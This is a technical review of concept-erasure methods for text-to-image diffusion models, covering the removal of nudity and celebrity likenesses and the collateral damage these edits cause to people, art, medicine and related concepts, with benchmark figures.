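In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the concept "sexual" into 16 prototypes, each standing for one way a picture can be sexual. They wrote 400 sexual prompts and paired each with a near miss that changes only the sexual part, for example by replacing a nude silhouette with casual clothing. The generator drew four pictures for each prompt. They subtracted the CLIP embeddings of the harmless pictures from those of the sexual ones and sorted the differences into 16 clusters, whose centres are the prototypes. For each prototype they then trained a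 short sequence of artificial tokens whose text embedding points in the same direction. When a user's prompt is similar enough to one of these, the generator steers away from that prototype only.

On the sexual prompts in I2P, this lowered the share of images a detector flagged from 54.5% to 1.7%, compared with 16.4% for ESD. It also changed ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 45.1 against ESD's 33.3. Because the method selects the prototype based on the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, it can't remove the visual ability that the test without text is meant to detect.

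The prototypes are also a rare chance to see what a set of near-miss pairs has isolated. Cai and colleagues listed the words closest to each one:

| What the prototypes capture | Number | Examples of the closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Female nudity and body parts | 4 | nude, topless, bathing, swimmer |
| Lingerie and swimwear | 3 | lingerie, garter, bikini |
| Men | 2 | shirtless, wrestlers, hikers |
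| Artistic styles | 4 | gothic, sculpted, black-and-white photography |
| Other | 3 | pin-up, women's names, "portrait" |

A specification might keep much of this content. A prompt about wrestlers or a bronze sculpture could be similar enough to a prototype to trigger the steering. One prototype is closest to a woman's first name and also matches the name of an Indian film star. Cai and colleagues attribute this to bias in the training data, and they call another prototype noise.

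Some of these associations may have come from how the pictures were paired. Each sexual picture and its near miss came from different prompts, so the faces or backgrounds could differ. The subtraction also compared every picture in one group of four with every picture in the other, even when the two started from different random noise. VisualErase's pairs match much more closely, because everything outside the clothes is identical.

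### What a pair leaves undefined

Even a perfect pair of pictures defines the concept only by the difference between them. In VisualErase that difference is clothing over the areas that NudeNet marks, so the method inherits NudeNet's definition of nudity. The difference doesn't capture purpose or pose. If the nude picture shows an openly sexual pose, its clothed partner shows the same pose, so training treats the pose as acceptable. Adding clothes to a picture of a sexual act may not make it harmless.

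The pairs also don't show how far the change should extend. A model that has learned to put clothes on 109 nude people may also put them on a life model, a nursing mother or the Venus de Milo, because no pair shows a nude that should stay as it is. The Van Gogh pairs have a similar gap. They match each painting with a realistic picture of the same scene, so the difference includes everything that separates a painting from a photograph, including some features that Monet's paintings share.

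A developer could mark such limits by pairing some pictures with themselves. If a nude from a life class is paired with itself, the bracketed term in the formula is zero and the model trains on the picture as usual. The model would then have to distinguish life classes from pornography while the picture is still partly noise, which may be impossible early in generation.

A generator that can still draw a life model has kept the ability to draw naked bodies, so a test without text prompts should find nudity even if the removal succeeded. Removing the visual knowledge completely makes sense only if the developer has decided to give up every nude, including those in medicine and art.

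## Can sexual content be removed without removing the person?

A developer may want to keep painted nudes and clothed portraits of real people, but stop the generator from putting a real person's face on a nude body. The developer can erase the person's likeness, or erase only the combination of that person and nudity. A private photograph that the model has memorised needs separate treatment, because an edit aimed at a name or at nudity may leave the photograph in the weights.

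### Erasing a likeness

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to erase many people at once. It changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, and starts with the words around a name. In "Paul Walker at a party", the embedding of "party" carries some information about Walker. Let $f$ be the embedding of such a word, and $g$ the embedding of the same word when "a person" replaces the name. MACE computes the matrix $W'$ that minimises

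$$\sum\|W'f-W_0\,g\|^2+\lambda\sum\|W'p-W_0\,p\|^2,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $p$ runs over the embeddings to preserve. After this edit, "party" gives roughly the output it would give in "a person at a party". The problem has the same form as UCE's, so a formula solves it directly, but this step leaves the name itself alone.

To deal with the name, the generator draws eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks the region that shows them. MACE then trains an adapter, a small addition to $W_K$ and $W_V$ built from two thin matrices, to reduce

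$$\sum\|A\odot M\|^2.$$

Here $A$ is the attention map for one word of the name. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies $A$ and $M$ entry by entry. Training therefore reduces the name's influence on the regions that form the person.

MACE uses a separate adapter for each person. Averaging 100 adapters would make them interfere with one another, so MACE instead records what each adapter outputs for its person's name. A second least-squares formula then finds one matrix that reproduces all these outputs as closely as possible while preserving the keep set.

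### People who share a first name

"Paul" has the same embedding in "a photo of Paul Walker" and "a photo of Paul Wesley", just as "naked" does in "the naked eye" and "the naked man". Any change to how the model responds to "Paul" therefore affects images of both men.

MACE limits the damage by training its adapters mostly on denoising steps 200 to 400, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. In this range, a vague outline is turning into a particular face. The protection is only partial, because the trained adapters are active at every step, including the early ones.

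Lu and colleagues tested the parts of MACE by erasing 100 celebrities, keeping 100 others, and running a celebrity detector on images of both groups. With only the edit to surrounding words, the detector still recognised 68% of the images of erased celebrities. Adding averaged adapters cut this to 0.1%, but the detector then recognised only 32% of the images of kept celebrities. Combining the adapters by formula instead of averaging them raised recognition to 62% for the kept celebrities, but also to 19% for the erased ones. Concentrating the training on the later steps improved both results, to 85% for the kept celebrities and 4% for the erased ones.

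In the published examples, the model can still generate Paul Wesley after Paul Walker is erased, and Bill Murray after Bill Clinton is erased. However, Lu and colleagues give no separate score for people who share a first name with an erased celebrity, and the average over 100 celebrities could hide a larger loss for this group.

### From 10 celebrities to 100

Besides erasing 100 celebrities at once, Li and colleagues erased groups of 10 and 50. The table shows the percentage of images that the detector recognised:

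| Method | Erased: 10 | Erased: 50 | Erased: 100 | Kept: 10 | Kept: 50 | Kept: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.0 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Concept ablation | 60.8 | 64.0 | 42.9 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 58.8 |
| UCE | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 31.9 | 20.9 |
| MACE | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 87.7 | 84.3 | 80.2 |
| SPEED | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

MACE gets slightly worse on both counts as the number grows, and its running time rises from 3.5 to 29 minutes. Lu and colleagues also saw a decline between 10 and 100, and warn that it could limit attempts to erase thousands of people. Concept ablation has broken the model by 100, lowering its CLIP score on everyday captions from 26.5 before editing to 14.9, so the apparent improvement in erasure from 50 to 100 is misleading.

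In tests by Farashah and colleagues with up to ten celebrities, over 98% of the images UCE produced for erased names still contained a face. UCE's low recognition rates therefore did not come from missing faces, as some of ESD's and AdvUnlearn's did.

*Semantic Surgery* (2025) leaves the weights alone and edits the embedding of each prompt. For a single target, the new embedding is

$$e'=e-\rho\,\Delta,\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\alpha-\beta)/0.02\big)},$$

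where $\Delta$ is the target's direction, $\alpha$ is the cosine between the prompt and that direction, and $\beta$ is a threshold. If $\alpha$ is 0.04 above the threshold, $\rho$ is 0.88 and the method subtracts most of the direction. If $\alpha$ is 0.04 below it, $\rho$ is only 0.12. The method ignores any target whose $\rho$ is under 0.5, so this prompt stays exactly as it was.

With 100 celebrities erased, the detector recognised about 0.5% of the erased group and 94% of the others. This is a better result than any weight edit in the table achieved, probably because the method doesn't act on most prompts for other people. But it protects people only when the provider controls how the model runs.

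### Is a name enough?

Faces also share visual structure, so erasing one person can change people with quite different names. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to separate each identity from this shared structure. When it erased Bruce Lee, the FID between images of Tom Cruise from before and after the edit was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD, an earlier method. For images of Marilyn Monroe, the figures were 3.3 and 6.7. Cruise's images may have changed more than Monroe's because they are easier to disturb, rather than because he and Lee are both men. When AdaVD erased Monroe, it also changed Cruise more than the other three retained celebrities.

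Erasure is also difficult when a picture contains two people. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested erasure methods on prompts that name one celebrity to remove and one to keep. Most of the older methods either altered the whole image or failed to remove the target. The exceptions were Safe Latent Diffusion and GLoCE, a method for local erasure.

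Users can also ask for a person in ways other than by name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erased ten celebrities using varied prompts instead of names alone, with 20 sets of prompts per person for most methods. It reports that this removed the ten more effectively and better preserved 15 other celebrities.

These tests all use famous people, whom the generator can draw by name and a detector can recognise. If someone has only a few photographs online, the generator may draw a stranger's face when given their name, so MACE has nothing to suppress. Erasing the name also gives no protection when a user supplies that person's photograph to an image editor, because the face comes from the photograph.

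### Erasing only the combination

Erasing a person's likeness prevents sexual images of them, but it also removes them from news illustrations, satire and ordinary portraits. Erasing nudity prevents nude images of anyone, including life models and medical patients. Both approaches delete content that is acceptable by itself to prevent the combination of a real person's likeness with nudity.

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced COGFD, a method for such cases. In one example, the model should no longer draw children drinking wine but should still draw children and wine separately.

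The same theme can appear in other words, such as "boys drink beer", so COGFD first builds a graph of related concepts. One language model proposes the entries and another checks them. The graph records three relations:

- two combinations have the same meaning;
- one combination includes another;
- a combination consists of certain parts.

The first two relations add to the list of what to erase, and the third identifies what to protect. When Nie and colleagues left out the third, the CLIP score for the parts fell from 29.8 to 25.0. When they left out the first, the erasure was weaker, and the score for the combinations rose from 22.4 to 27.7.

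COGFD then trains the generator to separate the features of the parts. For any prompt, let $D$ be the distance between the noise predictions of the edited and original models, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, the loss is

$$\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)}.$$

The first term shrinks as the model's behaviour on the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows if its behaviour on the parts changes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. Before training, every distance is zero and the loss is 1. If the combination moves by 2 and the parts by a total of 0.1, the loss drops to 0.62. If the parts move by a total of 1 instead, the loss rises to 1.43, so forgetting children or wine doesn't lower it.

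Training on the earliest quarter of the steps lowered the CLIP score for the combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, and for the parts from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter lowered the combinations' score only to 31.0. MACE instead concentrates on later steps, because a face becomes recognisable late. These timings could conflict when the combination to remove is a real person and nudity. The body takes shape before the face is recognisable, so an early edit can't use the face to identify the person and has to depend on the name in the prompt.

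The clearest results concern objects in painting styles. Nie and colleagues erased 100 combinations, one per edited model, such as a cat in sketch style. They trained each model until a classifier found neither the object nor the style in images of the erased combination. They then tested other combinations that shared one part with it:

| Method | Shared object still recognised, % | Shared style still recognised, % |
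|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Concept ablation | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |

SalUn seems to have removed the combination mostly by removing the style, and ESD damaged both parts. COGFD kept both parts, much as SAEParate did with its separated features. But COGFD did not fully separate the combination from its parts. Their CLIP scores had a correlation of 0.82 during training, although this was the lowest of the methods compared.

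Nie and colleagues also tested ten harmful themes, including underage drinking and smoking during pregnancy. They trained on one combination per theme and had people judge 495 images made from 99 other combinations. COGFD produced far fewer inappropriate images than the older methods in every theme, but no theme paired a real person with nudity.

The combination of nudity and a real person is harder to erase because a graph can list famous actors but not every private individual, and a name like "Maria Rossi" may refer to a real woman or an invented character. The language model would also have to determine whether an actor in a bikini belongs to the theme. If training stops only when both the person and the nudity have disappeared from the erased combination, a request for a nude celebrity should produce neither, which would be safe but less useful than a clothed portrait.

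### Combinations the model never saw

Removing every nude picture of a celebrity from the training data would not prevent the model from generating one. The model can learn her face from clothed photographs and nude bodies from pictures of other people. When a prompt asks for both, her name can influence the region of the image that becomes the face, and the word "nude" can influence the region that becomes the body.

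In a similar example from Nie and colleagues, a model that has unlearned the name "Superman" may still draw someone very like him if the prompt describes a man in blue tights and a red cape. The same ability to combine familiar parts in new ways lets a generator draw a cat in a space suit, so a developer can't remove that ability in general.

### A memorised photograph

A generator mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise some training images almost exactly. Suppose it has memorised a woman's private photograph from a web page with the caption "summer at the lake". Her name never appeared with the picture, so erasing her name may not change what that caption produces. Erasing nudity may not help either, because a photograph can be private for other reasons, such as showing someone in a hospital bed.

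Even a successful edit may block only one way of generating an image. Models edited with the erasure methods ESD and STEREO to remove Taylor Swift's likeness could still generate her face without a text prompt.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing training data from suppressing outputs. By its definition, MACE and COGFD are suppression methods, because they change what a trained model is likely to produce without guaranteeing that any training image has lost its influence. Removing a photograph means training a new model without it. Some methods reduce retraining, but they generally need a special training procedure from the start, so they don't work on existing generators.

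Retraining a model without a photograph removes the photograph's influence, but it may not remove the likeness of the person in it. Bogen and colleagues show this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model still drew a recognisable Mickey. A celebrity's likeness could survive in the same way through other people's photographs. If someone appears in only one picture, removing it is more likely to remove their likeness, though the model could still draw a person who happens to look similar.

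It is also unclear which pictures to remove. A request could cover only portraits of the woman, or also family photographs and pictures where she is in the background. Removing more of these leaves less of her likeness in the data but also deletes more pictures of other people. Software that searches for her face will also miss some images.

### What does data-protection law ask for?

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as legal obligations and some research. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is unsettled. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, and they can extend the deadline to 90 days.

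Deleting a file from a training set within 45 days is usually feasible, but retraining the model in that time is much harder. Lu and colleagues estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion takes over 150,000 GPU-hours, which would require about 140 GPUs running nonstop for the full 45 days. A company could handle many requests in one run, but new requests would keep arriving.

The right remedy depends on what the woman objects to. If she objects that the company used her photograph without consent, Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy, because the company would still be using a model trained on it. Suppression addresses the harm more directly if she objects to what the model shows other people. The EU ban on intimate imagery also concerns what a system produces.

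Suppression has some precedent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google should hide certain results from searches in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues expect that courts or regulators would judge suppression in a generative model by whether the effort was reasonable, partly by testing how hard the information is to extract. But suppression can conflict with deletion, because a filter that blocks a private photograph may need to retain information about it.

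The celebrity tests measure only how often a detector recognises a person in images generated from their name. They don't check for copies of training photographs. A company that has run MACE could tell the woman how rarely the model draws her when someone types her name, but it couldn't tell her that it has deleted her photograph from the model.

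## What else is lost when nudity is removed?

A generator edited to remove nudity may stop drawing people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* when they gave edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A person". Nearly every nude picture shows a person, so an edit aimed at nudity can suppress people too.

### When the person disappears

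Kim and colleagues divide the concepts that appear alongside a target into harmful ones, which should also be removed, and benign ones, which should be kept. They call the benign ones CARE, for co-occurring associated retained concepts. When the target is nudity, "naked" is harmful and "person" is benign. Other benign examples are stars for Van Gogh's style and fresh water for the tench.

The CARE score measures how well a concept entangled with the removed one survives. For nudity, that concept is "person". The edited model generates portraits from prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait", and CLIP compares each picture with the word "person" and the names of 80 unrelated objects. The score is the share of pictures that CLIP matches most closely to "person".

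The table gives this score as a percentage, along with how often nudity still appeared. "Learned inputs" are embeddings trained to bring nudity back. AGE is the method from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, and ReCARE is Kim and colleagues' method.

| Method | Person recognised, % | Nudity, ordinary prompts, % | Nudity, learned inputs, % | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
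| Unedited | 97 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 31.4 | 14.1 |
| SPM | 96 | 14.1 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 14.6 |
| MACE | 95 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 29.3 | 12.7 |
| ESD | 89 | 3.2 | 53.4 | 30.5 | 13.8 |
| UCE | 83 | 2.3 | 44.6 | 31.2 | 14.3 |
| AGE | 79 | 0.2 | 27.3 | 30.1 | 11.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 36 | 23.6 | 65.5 | 29.3 | 15.5 |
| STEREO | 11 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 29.1 | 17.8 |
| ReCARE | 94 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 30.5 | 13.9 |

STEREO removed all nudity on ordinary prompts, but CLIP recognised a person in only 11% of its portraits. Every older method that kept more than 80% of the people still produced nudity in more than a third of cases when given learned inputs. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found a similar tension between robustness and avoiding side effects when they erased objects and styles.

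The reported figure of 23.6% for images with nudity from ordinary prompts after AdvUnlearn looks wrong. The same paper gives 1.2% for prompts found by search, which should be harder to resist, and the VisualErase tests found no nudity on ordinary prompts after AdvUnlearn.

Kim and colleagues checked the CARE score by having people look for the benign concepts in the images. Across targets and methods, the human counts and the scores correlated at 0.905. The main exception was STEREO, whose portraits contained figures so degraded that they were barely recognisable. Its 11% therefore reflects bad pictures of people as well as missing people.

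A second check, in which Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, worked less well. The unedited generator's score fell from 97% to 47%, and AdvUnlearn's rose from 36% to 80%, the highest of all. Kim and colleagues say the ranking of methods stayed consistent, but these figures contradict that. The human counts are therefore better evidence of a loss than either automatic score.

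### A keep set taken from nude pictures

ReCARE tries to find the benign concepts automatically. It starts from 500 pictures that the unedited model draws for "A photo of a nude person". For each picture it takes the 50 closest words in CLIP's vocabulary, then keeps the 100 words that turn up most often. Next it measures how far each word's embedding $e$ lies from the direction of the target's embedding $t$, which has length 1:

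$$r(e)=\|e-(e\cdot t)\,t\|.$$

This is the length that remains after projecting out the target. If $e$ also has length 1, a cosine of 0.9 with the target leaves 0.44, and a cosine of 0.6 leaves 0.8. ReCARE sorts the words into six clusters. It discards the cluster with the smallest average $r$ as too close to nudity and the one with the largest as irrelevant. A second filter then drops individual words that pull their cluster towards the target. Usually 40 to 70 words remain, including "person", "woman", "figure" and "posture".

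Training uses this list in two losses. One keeps the edited model's predictions for the listed words close to the original model's. The other changes the response to "nudity" and to two learned embeddings that bring nudity back. Like ESD, ReCARE moves the prediction away from the target, but it starts from the prediction for the benign words instead of the one for an empty prompt. The model should therefore learn to draw something like a person when prompted for a nude.

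In tests, after 28 minutes of preparation and training, ReCARE kept 94% of the people, and learned inputs brought nudity back in only 11% of cases. With an unfiltered word list, the figures were 88% and 27%, so most of the benefit for people comes from having a list at all, and filtering it mainly makes the erasure stronger.

Kim and colleagues also combine resistance to learned inputs, the CLIP score and the CARE score into one number, which is 0.76 for ReCARE. For several other methods, the paper's values don't match its formula. The formula gives about 0.67 for SPM, which the paper lists at 0.30, and 0.39 for MACE, which it lists at 0.10. ReCARE still comes first, but by a smaller margin than in the paper.

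The larger problem is that the tests cover only content on the list. The list includes "person" and the ten words in a wider test, on which ReCARE averaged 95% and AdvUnlearn 47%. Pictures generated for "A photo of a nude person" are unlikely to show a clinic or a nursing mother, so words for those scenes are probably never added to it. The finer filter is also meant to remove "body", which Kim and colleagues consider too close to nudity. A developer who wants to keep anatomy drawings would want the model to keep responding to that word.

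Small changes in the wording of the anchor concept also affect how often the model still draws people. Kim and colleagues reran STEREO with different anchors and used an object detector to look for people in images generated from the prompt "A person". The detector found someone in 64% of images when the anchor was "person" and in 92% when it was "figure". The rate was 68% when the anchor was a language model's list of harmless things that often accompany nudity, such as beaches, saunas, yoga and necklaces. These describe the setting more than the person.

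### The rest of the body

Even when the person survives, an edit may remove more of the body than it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 ways of removing "not safe for work" content, including nudity, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. To see how precisely each one targeted nudity, they used NudeNet to count exposed body parts before and after the edit and computed

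$$\text{GRD}=\frac{N_{\text{intimate}}-N'_{\text{intimate}}}{N_{\text{intimate}}}-\frac{N_{\text{other}}-N'_{\text{other}}}{N_{\text{other}}}.$$

$N$ is the count before the edit and $N'$ is the count after it. The intimate parts are breasts, genitals and buttocks, and the others are harmless parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. If an edit removes 90% of the intimate parts and 80% of the others, the genital ratio difference is 10 percentage points. A negative value means the edit removed a larger share of the harmless parts than of the intimate ones.

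| Method | Genital ratio difference, points |
|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 12.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 10.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.1 |
| Concept ablation | 8.1 |
| SPM | 6.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 3.8 |
| MACE | 3.5 |
| UCE | 3.4 |
| ESD, other layers | −0.3 |
| SalUn | −6.4 |

None of these methods is very selective. Even the best reduced intimate parts by only 12 points more than feet and bellies. Raising Safe Latent Diffusion from its medium to its maximum setting narrowed its gap between the two by two thirds, which fits Schramowski and colleagues' observation that stronger settings add more and more cloth.

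The measure doesn't reflect how much an edit removes overall, so an edit that changes nothing and one that removes every body part both score zero. It also doesn't distinguish unwanted losses from acceptable ones. If the edited model replaces a nude with someone in a coat, the bare belly disappears along with the breasts, and a developer might be satisfied. The same loss would be a fault in a picture of a swimmer.

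SalUn had the worst result. It uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that respond most to the target, then trains the model to connect the target with safe pictures. Chen and colleagues think the unsafe pictures led the model to associate the entire human body with nudity. This is plausible, because nude pictures show feet and armpits as consistently as breasts, and nothing in them indicates which body parts count as nudity.

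But they didn't test this explanation by changing SalUn's pictures and measuring again. MACE also trains on unsafe pictures, but its score was positive. ESD uses no pictures, yet the version that trains the layers outside cross-attention scored slightly below zero. In the VisualErase tests, the edited model still produced nudity without a text prompt about as often as the original, which casts doubt on the idea that SalUn changed the model's visual understanding of the body. SalUn may instead have attached a broad change to the word "nudity", though the two studies trained it on different data.

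### Four kinds of neighbour

Measurements of nudity cover a narrow range of neighbours, so it helps to look at other concepts. EraseBench, the benchmark of Amara and colleagues, covers more than 100 concepts and sorts the neighbours of each target by their relation to it:

- **visual similarity**, such as cat and tiger;
- **artistic style**, such as Degas and Mary Cassatt;
- **subset and superset**, meaning members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppy;
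- **binomials**, or words that people often use as a pair, such as sun and moon.

A language model suggested candidates, and people then discarded those that the unedited generator couldn't draw well. Another language model wrote the prompts, which range from "A tiger" to a tiger "perched on a rocky outcrop surrounded by mountains". The table gives CLIP's average recognition rates for three of the four relations:

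| Method | Target, visual similarity, % | Similar objects, % | Similar artists, % | Other half of a pair, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE preserves similar objects, but the target still appears in 41.8% of images. ESD lowers that to 24.5% but loses about a fifth of the similar objects. Receler lowers it to 8.1% with hardly any further loss, so stronger removal doesn't always do more damage. It does with artists, where Receler leaves only 22.8% of the similar artists recognisable, compared with 40.3% for ESD. For the subset and superset group, Receler reduced recognition of the neighbouring concepts from 92.1% to 36.7%.

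The ranking for animals doesn't fully hold for nudity. UCE preserved neighbouring concepts best for animals, but when nudity was removed, it kept fewer people than ESD, MACE or SPM in Kim and colleagues' main table. The difference may not be large, as another table in the same paper gives UCE 91% instead of 83%.

Amara and colleagues also tested 12 sensitive concepts and scored them with the same kind of harmonic mean as in the MACE tests. For visually similar concepts, Receler scored 68.5 out of 100, AdvUnlearn 67.7 and UCE 63.2. The order reversed in the subset and superset group, which contains nudity, with UCE at 62.6, AdvUnlearn at 58.3 and Receler at 56.3.

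We can learn little about nudity from these scores, because its group also includes guns, bikinis and fights, and the other groups include kimonos, tattoos, blood and cigarettes. The Venus de Milo would be a good test of over-erasure for nudity, and gymnastic clothing would be a good one for bikinis, but the published averages don't show the result for either.

**Damage to recognisable pictures.** A picture of a tiger can be recognisable but badly drawn. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on people's judgements of visible distortions. A higher score means fewer distortions. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4. This was slightly lower than after MACE or AdvUnlearn, even though UCE preserved recognition best. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that had not been targeted for erasure. They generally preferred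 the unedited model's images to UCE's, both for quality and for having fewer distortions.

When Amara and colleagues added tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve while erasing "cat", pictures of those animals improved. But distortions remained, and the generator gradually started producing cats again as the list grew. Protecting houses, elephants and boats didn't help. The same could happen if a developer protects life models and bathers while erasing nudity, although the experiment doesn't show how soon nudity would return.

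Erasing a concept together with its synonyms seems safer than erasing the concept alone. The average distortion score was 78.3 with synonyms and 71.9 without. This is a reason to erase "naked" along with "nudity", provided the synonyms belong to the target.

### Attributes that move to other objects

Some damage appears only when a prompt gives an object attributes. Saha and colleagues combined each of 79 objects with up to three attributes (size, colour and material), producing prompts like "small red wooden car". When they erased "bird", the edited models stopped drawing birds for the prompt "bird" but still drew one for "red bird". Removing "blue couch" also removed blue chairs.

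Averaged over all erasures, CLIP still recognised the target or one of its variants in 23% to 34% of images, depending on the method. It recognised concepts that should have been preserved in 53% to 67% of images, down from 92% before the edits. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target. Preservation was much lower than in EraseBench, where unrelated objects such as houses were unaffected. This may be because images here had to match unusual descriptions, such as a wooden car or a metallic animal.

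Saha and colleagues also found that after an object is erased, its attributes appear more often on other objects in the image. They tested prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", where the couch was the object to erase, and checked whether the plant turned blue. The unedited model made this kind of mistake in 35% of images. The rate rose to 52% after editing with UCE, 57% with RECE (a related edit of the cross-attention weights), and 59% to 61% with MACE, AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM.

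Attention maps suggest how this happens. In one example, the prompt describes a wooden bench and a bird. Before the edit, "wooden" mainly influences the region where the bench forms. After the edit removes the bench, "wooden" influences the bird's region instead, and the model draws a wooden bird.

An edit that removes nudity might do something similar. If the prompt is "an elderly nude man and a nurse" and the man disappears, the nurse could become elderly. Saha and colleagues left the category "person" out of their benchmark, so it can't show whether this happens, or whether the word "nude" can attach to someone else in the picture.

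Erasing the surviving variants one after another can reduce them. For "couch" and "teddy bear", this worked much better than erasing all 63 variants at once. Nudity has no such short list of variants, and each extra erasure may do more damage to related concepts.

### What FID and CLIP score miss

Most erasure papers measure side effects with FID and CLIP score on thousands of everyday captions. Both are computed over the whole collection, so they barely change when the model completely loses the ability to draw something rare. Suppose 1% of the captions describe medical examinations, and the edited model fails on all of them, lowering their CLIP scores from 31 to 20. The overall score would fall by only 0.11, which is also the difference between SPM and the unedited model in Kim and colleagues' table.

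FID also fails to measure whether images match their prompts. A generator that ignored every prompt and returned random real photographs would have a nearly perfect FID.

This can mislead badly. In Kim and colleagues' Van Gogh experiment, the share of images in which CLIP detected stars that should have been there fell from 89% to 5% after MACE erased the style. Yet the FID improved from 14.1 to 12.6, the best value of any method in that test.

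CLIP score takes the prompt into account, but a low value doesn't show what went wrong. After removing nudity, AdvUnlearn and MACE both scored 29.3, but CLIP recognised people in 36% of AdvUnlearn's portraits and 95% of MACE's. Everyday captions usually describe several things, so an image that shows the kitchen but not the cook can still match its caption fairly well.

Edits that do very little can also score well on these measures. When Chen and colleagues targeted nudity, violence and horror together, the version of ESD that trains layers outside cross-attention had the best FID of the 13 methods, 17.8, but reduced the number of unsafe images by only 5%. MACE had the worst FID, 51.2, though it had a good one in Kim and colleagues' test, which targeted only nudity. A quality score therefore applies only to the edit and target tested.

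### Women, skin tone, art and medicine

OpenAI found that filtering sexual images out of training data removed more women than men. Testing whether an edit has the same effect would require matching prompts for both sexes, but Kim and colleagues tested "woman", "lady" and "girl" without testing "man" or "boy". After AdvUnlearn, CLIP recognised the prompted concept in 86% of the images for "woman", 64% for "girl" and 36% for "person". After STEREO, it did so in 42% for "woman", 55% for "girl" and 11% for "person". "Woman" and "girl" scored higher than "person" after both edits, which is surprising if nudity is closely tied to women inside the model. But the paper gives a score from before the edits only for "person", and "woman" may simply be easier for CLIP to match.

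Their counts of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts do separate the sexes, though mostly for content that should go:

| Method | Women's breasts and genitals | Men's genitals | Men's chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 115 | 49 | 11 |
| ESD | 31 | 29 | 0 |
| UCE | 35 | 24 | 0 |
| MACE | 41 | 23 | 3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| STEREO | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| ReCARE | 8 | 22 | 0 |

Every edit in the table removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. ReCARE, for example, removed 93% of female nudity and 55% of male nudity. Some of the remaining male detections could be false alarms, so the true gap may be smaller. Five of the six edits also removed all the bare male chests, which many specifications would keep, but there were only 11 to begin with, and some of those men may have been nude.

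Neither Kim and colleagues nor Amara and colleagues report results by skin tone. Schramowski and colleagues counted nudity in their measurements with country names, so those measurements can't show whether clothed people from some countries became harder to generate. An evaluation could use the same portrait prompts with different skin tones and compare how often a recognisable person with the requested skin tone appears before and after the edit.

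The closest result for art is on the word "venus", which CLIP detected in 60% of images after AdvUnlearn, 31% after STEREO and 99% after ReCARE. But "venus" can also mean the planet, and an image can match the word without depicting a classical nude well. EraseBench includes many paintings, but its tests on them erase artists' styles, not nudity.

Medical images are almost absent from these benchmarks. EraseBench includes veins as a neighbour of blood and lungs as a neighbour of cigarettes, but it averages their results with those for churches and riots. Neither pair shows how removing nudity affects generated mammograms or drawings of childbirth.

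## How can anyone tell that the concept is gone?

Claims that a generator no longer produces nudity are usually based on running an automatic detector on one image per prompt. The result depends on the prompts, the starting noise and what the detector counts as nudity.

### Where the prompts and the counts come from

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P from prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They chose 26 keywords for seven kinds of inappropriate content, such as violence and sexual content. For each keyword, they took the prompts of up to 250 images from Lexica, a search site for generated pictures. Lexica matches keywords with images rather than prompts, so many of the prompts sound harmless. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

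I2P is therefore a good test for nudity that the prompt doesn't explicitly request. But only 931 of its 4,703 prompts are in the sexual category, so a nudity rate for the whole set will look much lower than a rate for the sexual prompts alone.

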